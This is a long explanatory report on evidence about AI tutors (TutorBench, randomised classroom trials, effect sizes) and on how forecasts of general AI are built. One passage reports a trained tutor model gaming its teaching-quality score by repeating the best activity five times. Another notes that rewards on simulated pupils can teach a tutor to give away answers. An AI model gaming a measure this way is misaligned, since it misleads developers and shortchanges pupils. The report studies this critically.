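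In longer conversations without detailed instructions, LearnLM's replies won 66% of the time and GPT-4o's won 46%. With the instructions, GPT-4o caught up, at 70% to LearnLM's 67%. So tutoring training seems to have mattered most when the model had no detailed instructions on how to teach. This is useful because few pupils would write such instructions themselves. Google has since built LearnLM into Gemini.

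Other developers let a tutor practise on simulated pupils. One method that Adak and colleagues describe rewards a reply for its teaching quality and for how likely a model of the student is to get the next question right. If the reward puts too much weight on immediate success, the tutor learns to give away answers. If it strongly favours withholding answers, students solve fewer problems in the short run. Teachers who have tried simulated pupils also find them unrealistically attentive, so a tutor could do very well with them and still be unable to handle a pupil who is drawing instead of listening.

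Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, show how training a model on a measure of good teaching can go wrong. They scored plans of five activities from −1 to 1 by how well each choice suited the learner, then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, towards the highest-scoring choices. On 30 cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly, the trained model averaged 0.42, compared with Gemini's 0.05. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the new plans 3.03 out of 5, down from 4.46.

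Since the measure scored each activity separately, the highest-scoring plan repeated the best activity five times, and the trained model did that in every case. If practice exercises suited the learner, she got five rounds of them. The trained model's explanations had also become generic, which may partly explain the fall in ratings. A developer who looked only at the score would have released the worse tutor. Even before training, the educators' ratings of Gemini's plans had no clear relation to the score.

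### What scaling has improved

| Part of the job | How soon someone can check it | Best current evidence on models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | At once | Far beyond school level in mathematics |
| Diagnosing a misconception | Minutes, with another question | Find nearly all planted errors (*TrussTutor-Bench*), but can miss the difficulty behind them |
| Choosing the next step | From the next exercise to several weeks | Near the ideal in a simple game; unclear for a series of lessons |
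| Holding back the answer | At once for a leak; at the next unaided test for the benefit | Good with instructions, less reliable without |
| Motivating pupils | Minutes for effort, months for attitude | Best model succeeds in 67% of immediate replies (*TutorCaseBench*) |
| Running a group | Minutes for order, a term for the rest | Mostly simulated classes |
| Planning a year | The end of the year | Plans for an hour or a few weeks |
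| Duties of care | Days to years, sometimes never | Not covered by these tests |
| Dealing with parents | Months | Not covered; studies of persuasion are the nearest |

Scaling has clearly improved models' subject knowledge and probably their ability to detect errors, both of which people can check quickly. Its effect on the rest of tutoring is less certain. On TutorBench, OpenAI's models rose from 36% for GPT-4o to 55% for GPT-5 in August 2025. They then stayed between 49% and 57% up to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Muse Spark's 12-point lead shows that higher scores were possible, but not whether the lead came from scaling or from training for this kind of task.

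On TutorCaseBench, the stronger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat the same companies' cheaper models by 8, 9 and 18 points on immediate replies, but by only 3, 3 and 7 points on plans for several weeks. The cheaper models were also slightly older, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Giving models strategies from similar cases improved immediate replies for ten of the eleven models, with an average gain of 10 points across all eleven, but didn't help with the plans.

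Adak and colleagues report that researchers have begun to build simulated classrooms in which several artificial pupils interact. Small errors in how these pupils behave could add up over many conversations, so a tutor that keeps order among them may fail to do so with children. None of these studies tested a plan for a whole school year.

Even a long trial might not show how well a system can carry out a teacher's duties of care. A teacher who notices bruises on a child's arm, or a sudden change in her behavior, has to decide whether to report it. Suppose that one pupil in 100 is in serious danger, and that a system flags 90% of those pupils and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 pupils, it would flag nine of the ten in danger and about 50 others. Investigators would have to look into all of these roughly 59 cases to tell them apart, and the school might never learn about the child the system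 missed.

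## What happened when language models taught

TutorBench and similar tests score what a model writes to a pupil. To find out whether pupils learn from it, researchers run randomised trials. They decide by lottery who learns with a model and who learns without one, then test both groups. The usual measure of the result is the effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score with AI} - \text{average score without AI}}{\text{SD of the scores}}$$

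If pupils' scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 marks and the group with the model averages 4.5 marks more, the effect is 0.3 SD. That would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile of her year group to about the 62nd.

### What human tutors achieve

In 1984 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise results by two standard deviations, or "two sigma". An effect that large would move an average pupil to the 98th percentile, as Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* explains. Sal Khan, founder of the online learning charity Khan Academy, is among those who hope AI tutors will achieve gains that large.

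Researchers no longer treat Bloom's figure as typical. The experiments behind it lasted about three weeks and tested one narrow topic, according to the company blog Glite (2025). Besides being tutored, the pupils took extra tests, corrected their mistakes and tried again until they reached a high mark. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* reports that nobody has replicated the result, and *Five recent AI tutoring studies* estimates that the attempts have averaged about 0.5 SD.

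In 2011 Kurt VanLehn reviewed studies that compared tutoring with no tutoring, and found an effect of 0.79 SD for human tutors and 0.76 SD for computer tutors that checked each step of a pupil's working. Software was therefore matching human tutors on short courses long before language models. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that reviews of randomised trials, many of them in ordinary schools, now put the average effect of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD. This figure is probably lower partly because schools use general tests, which pick up less of what a tutor taught than tests written for the lesson.

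An effect of 0.3 SD is still large. The median randomised intervention in schools raises results by 0.10 SD, according to a review cited in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026).

### Teachers in charge of the model

Li and colleagues ran the largest of the recent trials, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. They helped instructors build whatever AI tools the instructors thought would suit their students. Some built coaches that asked guiding questions, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers. A lottery determined which instructors started at once and which waited a term. The researchers then compared each class's results in supervised exams with those from earlier years.

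Results improved by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with AI tools than in the classes still waiting for them, or by 0.32 in an analysis of individual students. Human tutoring has about the same effect, though the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51. The instructors had also redesigned part of their courses with technical help, which might have improved their teaching even without AI. The study had no third group with the same help but no AI, which would have shown how much the models contributed.

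A trial at the University of Maryland found instead that grades were lower in courses with an AI assistant. In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen by lottery, added an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower in those courses, and 0.37 lower when they compared only sections of the same course.

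But only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If it harmed only its users, they would have to have lost about 2.5 SD on average, which is more than Bloom thought a tutor could add. The assistant could have harmed other students indirectly, for instance if their instructors explained less because students could ask it instead. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers could account for much of the difference. The trial is better evidence about how people set up such tools than about whether they harm learning. The default mode answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer.

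Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over. In half the classes, the teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning mode, and the class then discussed it before the teacher summed up. After eight weeks, these classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others. Teachers in both groups had the same training. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company ran the tests.

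Google and Fab AI equate this 0.26 SD gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. The figure in years is so large because pupils in poorer countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in an ordinary school year. Stronger pupils also gained more than weaker ones. On the trial's linear estimate, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

An earlier trial by the World Bank in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) also relied on teachers. For six weeks, secondary pupils stayed after school to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, while a teacher guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. The control group had no after-school sessions, so part of the gain may have come from the extra hours of English.

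In other trials, the model assisted human tutors. Tutor CoPilot suggests what an online tutor might say next, and the tutor decides whether to use it. When Rose Wang and colleagues tested it in the United States, pupils' chance of mastering a topic rose by four percentage points, with the largest gains among pupils of the least experienced tutors.

The British company Eedi had Google's LearnLM write replies for human tutors to check. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), the tutors approved about three drafts in four with few or no changes, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Pupils then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. With 165 pupils, that difference is suggestive at most. The model also had a record of what each pupil had studied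 and struggled with over the previous 20 weeks, which many tutors lack.

### Models on their own

Northcutt and colleagues, who had tutors judge lesson plans for the GRE, also made the most direct comparison with human tutors. In it, 2,383 students took a practice test and then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. All then took a second test without help. The students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched unrelated videos and by 0.6 points less than those with human tutors.

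Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent, but their test had only just over one and a half degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information an estimate rests on. With so few, the result could depend heavily on which human tutors took part. The claim also held for mathematics but not for the verbal questions. The students were probably keener than most, since the researchers had invited about 70,000 and excluded sessions in which people made little effort.

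The price of the model made little difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro at a twentieth of the cost. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, passed the equivalence test at about seven cents a session. These comparisons between single models are rough, but they provide no evidence that a more powerful model teaches this material much better.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Harvard undergraduates learned one physics topic from a tutor based on GPT-4 and another in a class where an experienced instructor had them work on problems together. They learned about twice as much from the AI, an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations according to the website Live in the Future. But the study covered 194 students at a very selective university, each AI lesson took under an hour,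 and the test came straight afterwards. The Harvard team had also built the tutor for that course, so their own teaching skill went into it.

### Help during practice, and exams without it

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can help pupils do better in practice but learn less. More than 800 secondary pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with their notes and textbook, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld answers. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only notes and a textbook, but 17% lower in the exam that followed, when they had no help. Pupils given hints scored 127% higher in practice than the textbook group and about the same in the exam.

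A company that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer and copied it, and didn't notice that they had learned less.

Two experiments with university students suggest that giving answers freely doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. On tests taken without AI, these students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others right afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had asked ChatGPT to explain things and faded for the few who had it write the essay, but students chose how to use it, so other differences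 between them may explain this.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 students prepare for an exam from a textbook (*AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*). Access to an AI tutor raised their results by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it from the start did 0.21 SD better than those who had to read on their own first. One might expect the opposite from the Turkish results.

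In both university experiments, students could earn more money by doing well without help, so they had a reason to use the model to learn. A fourteen-year-old with a page of problems may only want to finish it. If that explains the difference, a tutor for children has to give them a reason to care about the method, as well as decide when to reveal an answer.

### Pupils who don't ask

Oreopoulos and Low followed ordinary classes for two school years in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In 18 middle schools, they chose by lottery which year groups would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other year groups had their usual remedial work, often with other software. Mathematics results rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. Pupils who stayed in the sessions for a full second year gained about 0.14 SD.

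This is roughly what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises without any AI. Pupils rarely used the tutor, even though it was free and one click away during a compulsory session. Of those whose messages the researchers could match to exercises, 96% tried it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Only 14.5% of the pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 9% were off the subject, such as requests for jokes. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased, a pupil demanded the answer because he had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

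A good teacher would treat that message as the most important one of the lesson and wouldn't have needed to wait for it, whereas Khanmigo mostly waited. From January 2026, it opened automatically when a pupil started an exercise, but the researchers saw no change in how often pupils wrote to it. In a small related experiment, the researchers required some pupils to use an AI tutor after mistakes. Pupils with AI help did better on the next question, but any benefit a week later was small and uncertain.

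Educators have for years called this pattern the "five-percent problem", because only about 5% of pupils use learning software as much as its makers recommend. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a partial exception in Arizona, where half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, an AI tutor that let them talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher. Only 6% used it for 30 minutes a week. The pupils who solved at least two problems later scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they were not randomly assigned and may simply have been more willing to practise.

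*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) summarises a Stanford research brief. In one study of pupils working alone, 40% to 47% never opened the AI platform. Human oversight got more pupils to use the tools but did not raise their achievement. The strongest results came from tools that help human tutors.

Another approach is to stop relying on pupils to ask for help. In Taiwan, nearly 800 secondary pupils learned programming with the same AI tutor for five months. For half of them, a separate program chose each problem based on how they were doing. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* says these pupils did better in the final exam than those who followed a fixed order. Similarly, in the Eedi trial, a conversation opened whenever a pupil's answer revealed a misconception.

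The table gives the details of these trials. Unless it says otherwise, the results are from tests without AI.

| Trial | Learners | Model | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students, mostly in the US | Various, chosen by instructors | Classes still waiting for AI tools | A term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 US undergraduates | GPT-4o | Courses without the assistant | A semester | −0.29 to −0.37 SD in course grades |
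| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 US pupils, roughly 11 to 14 | Khanmigo | Usual remedial mathematics | Two school years | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, 13 or over | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Usual mathematics lessons | Eight weeks | +0.26 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 students, mostly 18 to 23 | 13 AI tutors from 2026 | Live human tutors | One hour | 0.6 points lower, roughly equal |
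| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | Mostly GPT-4o | The same task without AI | 35 minutes | +0.21 SD after a week |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students in Europe | GPT-4 | Textbook only | 25 minutes | +0.23 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Over 800 Turkish pupils, about 14 to 17 | GPT-4 | Notes and textbook | Four lessons | −17% with the ordinary chatbot, no clear change with hints |
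| Kestin and colleagues | 194 US undergraduates | GPT-4 | Active-learning class | One lesson each way | +0.73 to +1.3 SD |
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 Nigerian secondary pupils | Copilot (GPT-4) | No after-school sessions | Six weeks | +0.23 SD in English |
| Wang and colleagues | About 1,800 US school pupils | GPT-4 | Tutors without suggestions | About two months | +4 points in topics mastered |
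| LearnLM and Eedi | 165 UK pupils, 13 to 15 | LearnLM, with tutors checking | Human tutors by text | Part of summer 2025 | 66.2% against 60.7% on new problems |

The largest effect comes from short lessons with university students, and the smallest clear gain from two years with whole groups of struggling pupils. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to duration, because the trials also differ in the students' ages, the subject and the test. But anyone who expects the Harvard result in an ordinary school needs a reason to think it would last for a year with pupils who didn't volunteer.

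### Schools built around AI

Alpha School, a group of private schools that began in Texas, has tried using software for something closer to the whole job of teaching. Its pupils learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day. Adults, called guides, motivate them and run projects for the rest of the day. Alpha says that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others and its classes score in the top few per cent nationally.

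The software's effect can't be determined from those scores. Parents chose the school, and in Austin they pay about $40,000 a year, so their children probably differ from others in support at home as well as in starting level. Comparing each child with others who began at the same score accounts for starting level, but not for motivation or for children who leave because the method doesn't suit them. The school also rewards pupils for progress, and much of its software is adaptive exercises rather than conversation with a language model.

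A fairer comparison would follow children who entered a lottery for places at such a school. The winners and losers would be alike at the start, including in how much their parents wanted the school. Even then, good results would show only that software works well alongside adults who motivate students, because Alpha still relies on people for motivation, the part of teaching that Khanmigo handled worst.

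### A trial of the whole job

Most of these trials tested models that are now well out of date. In Turkey, GPT-4 gave the right answer to the practice problems only about half the time, whereas current models prove new theorems. A weak result from 2023 or 2025 doesn't show that a model would teach badly today. But better models won't necessarily fix every problem the trials found. A chatbot that is always right is even more useful to pupils who copy its answers, and the pupils in Tennessee ignored Khanmigo for reasons other than its mathematics.

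The successes cover only part of teaching. In each case, someone other than the model had chosen the course, brought the learners to it and taken responsibility for them. To test whether a model can do the whole job, researchers would have to put it in charge of a class for a year.

Researchers could recruit 240 classes of ten-year-olds and randomly assign 80 to each of three arrangements: a teacher working as usual, a teacher with an AI system, and an AI system in charge. In the third group, the system would plan the year, teach, settle quarrels and talk to parents. An adult would stay in the room for safety and record every time she stepped in. If she spent each morning persuading pupils to start work, the system would not have done the whole job, however good their test results. Schools would need to try this with one subject for a term before risking a child's whole year on it.

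About 80 classes in each group would be enough to compare test results. Suppose, as before, that the averages of similar classes vary by 0.25 SD, and that researchers want to rule out a loss of more than 0.10 SD, as much as a typical school intervention gains. The number of classes needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25^2 \times (1.64 + 0.84)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 77$$

The 1.64 keeps the chance of passing a system that is 0.10 SD worse than the teachers to 5%. The 0.84 gives a system as good as the teachers an 80% chance of passing.

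Pupils would take tests without AI in July and again a year later, after all of them had spent that year with ordinary teachers. Examiners who don't know which group each pupil was in would mark the tests. The second test would show whether the teaching helped at first but did harm later, as happened at the US Air Force Academy. The researchers would also record absences, friendships and complaints from parents. They would count every child in the group the lottery chose, including those whose parents moved them out. Otherwise, the AI classes might look good only because the unhappiest children had left.

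The company should be free to update its system during the year, as Google did in Sierra Leone, because a frozen version would be out of date before the results came in. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which concerns an AI tutor for English science exams, explores using rapid randomised trials to keep up with changing tools. Such trials could help choose the system for the long trial. Eedi's *Launched* announces a medium-sized trial, with 1,525 pupils and four groups over 12 weeks, though the trial tests a tutor rather than a replacement for the teacher.

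If the AI classes matched the others on both tests and the adult rarely had to step in, that would be strong evidence that a model can teach children of this age. If the classes with both a teacher and an AI system did best, schools would have a good reason to buy the system and keep the teacher.

Even this trial would be too small to judge how well the system protects children. If one child in 100 is in serious danger, as assumed earlier, each group of about 2,400 pupils would include about 24 such children, too few to distinguish a system that detects 90% of them from one that detects 80%.

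## How forecasts of general AI are built

Forecasters have to use indirect evidence to estimate when an AI system could take charge of a class for a year, because nobody has yet tried it and even a failed trial wouldn't show when a better system might succeed. They estimate how much computing a brain-like system would need, extend trends in test results, simulate AI research, or ask people who follow the field.

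### Computing anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report that became known as "Bio Anchors". Earlier forecasters, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train a system as capable as a person, and when a developer could afford it:

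1. Estimate how large a network has to be to do as much computation per second as a human brain.
2. Use scaling laws to estimate how much training a network of that size needs.
3. Project how fast the computing available for the largest training run will grow, counting better algorithms as extra computing.
4. Find the year in which the available computing reaches the required amount.

The estimate in the second step could be off by an enormous factor. A network that can learn from one-second tasks needs far less computing than one that must practice on month-long tasks, because a month contains about 2.6 million seconds. Cotra thought the skill most likely to need such long practice tasks was the ability to learn something complicated from scratch, which critics say language models still lack. She made several estimates, called "anchors", and took a weighted average. The largest counted all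 the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

If the available computing is $C_{\text{now}}$, the requirement is $C_{\text{needed}}$, and the amount available multiplies by $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\log(C_{\text{needed}}/C_{\text{now}})}{\log g}$$

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gap in 2020 at a factor of about a trillion. Cotra expected effective computing to multiply by about 3.6 a year, as did Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. According to Epoch AI's later data, the true figure was 10.7. Closing the gap would take almost 22 years at a constant 3.6, until around 2042, but under 12 years at 10.7, until around 2032. Cotra's own calculation was more complicated and gave a median of around 2050.

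Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of computing about 30% more useful every year. The actual gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for general AI because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as that image test. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's version gives 2030 instead of 2043.

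The main objection to computing anchors is that an elaborate calculation can depend on one or two guesses. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection at the time, though his main concern was the price of chips. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the computing required will be affordable within a few decades even on an extravagant estimate, it is harder to insist that general AI must be centuries away.

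That defence works only if computing power is the main thing missing. Byrnes thinks present systems learn in the wrong way, and LeCun thinks they predict the wrong thing. Cotra's method doesn't address either objection, because it assumes that somebody will know how to train the system once the computing power is affordable.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered the bar because she decided that AI able to automate most AI research would transform the world even if it could not yet do everything a remote worker does. In March 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely over the following three to five years (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Planned Obsolescence). In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, she said that AI research there seemed to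 have passed the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her recent statements are about the automation of research, and she bases them on what models can do rather than on comparisons with brains.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters can now extrapolate from test results, which they mostly lacked in 2020. The most influential series is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

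METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. A model then attempts the same task six times. When METR has results for a large set of tasks, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

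$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 0.845, the predicted success rate is 80% for tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But anyone deciding whether to leave a system alone with children would want to know its 99% horizon.

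An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 80% is an average over tasks of about that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

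To turn horizons into a forecast, we need a starting point, a rate of growth and a target. Take an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in mid-May 2026 as the start, and a work-year of 2,000 hours as the target. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{3.1} \approx 9.3$$

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and other recent estimates are around four months. The table applies these rates to the work-year and three other targets.

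| Target for the 80% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | January 2029 | January 2030 | September 2032 |
| A hundred years (200,000 hours) | April 2030 | September 2031 | September 2035 |

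The choice of target matters as much as the trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, raising the target from a month of work to a year delays the date by 14 months, which is more than the difference between the two faster trends for either target. There is no agreed target. Kokotajlo has asked whether an 80% horizon of one month is enough for an Automated Coder, or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. According to the AI Futures Project, he cut his own requirement from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, that brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the trend.

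The forecast growth rate depends on which years the forecaster includes. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the time horizon, the length of tasks models can complete, grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, whereas results from 2024 and 2025 models suggest that it doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows tenfold a year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling every 170 days and concluded that models would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years. That forecast requires about 8.6 doublings, which would take less than three years at four months each.

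Even the starting point is uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Cotra points out that people had been timed on only five of the 19 tasks in METR's task set that take them over eight hours. METR relied on estimates for the others. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

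Drawing a straight line also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the usual straight-line extrapolation assumes.

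Tasks may not keep getting harder in the same way once they are very long. Cotra argues that you can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If some AI systems can do the pieces and others can plan and coordinate them, the horizon for whole projects could rise sharply once models can do about two weeks of work. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

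A school year is harder to classify as one long task or many short ones. If it consists of 39 separate weeks with good notes between them, a system that can run one week could run them all. But if a student only starts to talk in March because of something the teacher did in October, the weeks can't be treated as separate tasks so easily.

The main objection to extending METR's trend is that its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR acknowledges this and expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it has found similar growth in other fields, from different starting levels. This partly answers the objection, because a field with a shorter horizon is only delayed if its growth rate is the same. If the horizon for some kind of classroom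 work were 100 times shorter than for software, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

But the growth rate may also be lower on messy work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. He says that in OpenAI's own data, the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, the delay for messy work will grow over time rather than stay at two years.

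Horizons can vary widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster who started from those tasks would conclude that models had already reached a horizon of one work-year.

METR has tried to meet the objection by changing its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add evidence from new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the full title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff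 judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks require judgement, but still not the kind needed with an upset colleague or a pupil who won't start work.

### Simulating AI research

A straight-line forecast doesn't account for the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, or that money and chips will run short. The AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, is meant to account for both. The AI Futures Project divides the future into three stages.

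In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The original model extended METR's time horizon until it reached the level the forecaster thought an Automated Coder would need. The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. Its length depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company. In the third stage, AI systems do all the research and improve themselves. The project then applies its very rough conversion from research ability to ability at other mental work.

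Each simulation draws its inputs, such as how quickly horizons double and how fast new ideas become harder to find, from ranges the forecaster has chosen. Running many simulations gives a spread of dates. Some inputs come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

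The most disputed choice is the shape of the curve. In the earlier model that the project used for AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario, each doubling of the time horizon could take about 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist and blogger who writes as titotal argued that the forecasters had given little reason for this curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that it produced an early date almost regardless of what models could do at the start.

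The last point follows from adding up the doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, all of them together, however many there are, take

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. It reaches a work-year after about 34 months if it starts at 15 minutes, and after about 41 months if it starts at one second. A starting horizon 900 times shorter therefore delays the work-year by only seven months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be almost four years.

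Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms, corrected the model, and moved his own median for general AI from 2031 to 2033. He and Kokotajlo still prefer a curve that steepens. They argue that a system that does better than people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. That is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that it has started to, or by how much. Kokotajlo suspected in December that the recent speed-up came from developers rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace.

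When Kokotajlo replaced the steepening curve with a constant doubling time, his median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster recent trend, it moved back to 2030. The project has since admitted two further mistakes in the AI 2027 model: a programming error and not properly accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Correcting how the model handled AI speeding up research before coding is fully automated moved its forecast about two years later.

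In August 2026 the project added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, because nobody knew what time horizon it required. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the quantity (uplift − 1). If it doubles every $d$ months, the wait until uplift grows from $u$ to $U$ is

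$$T = d \, \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

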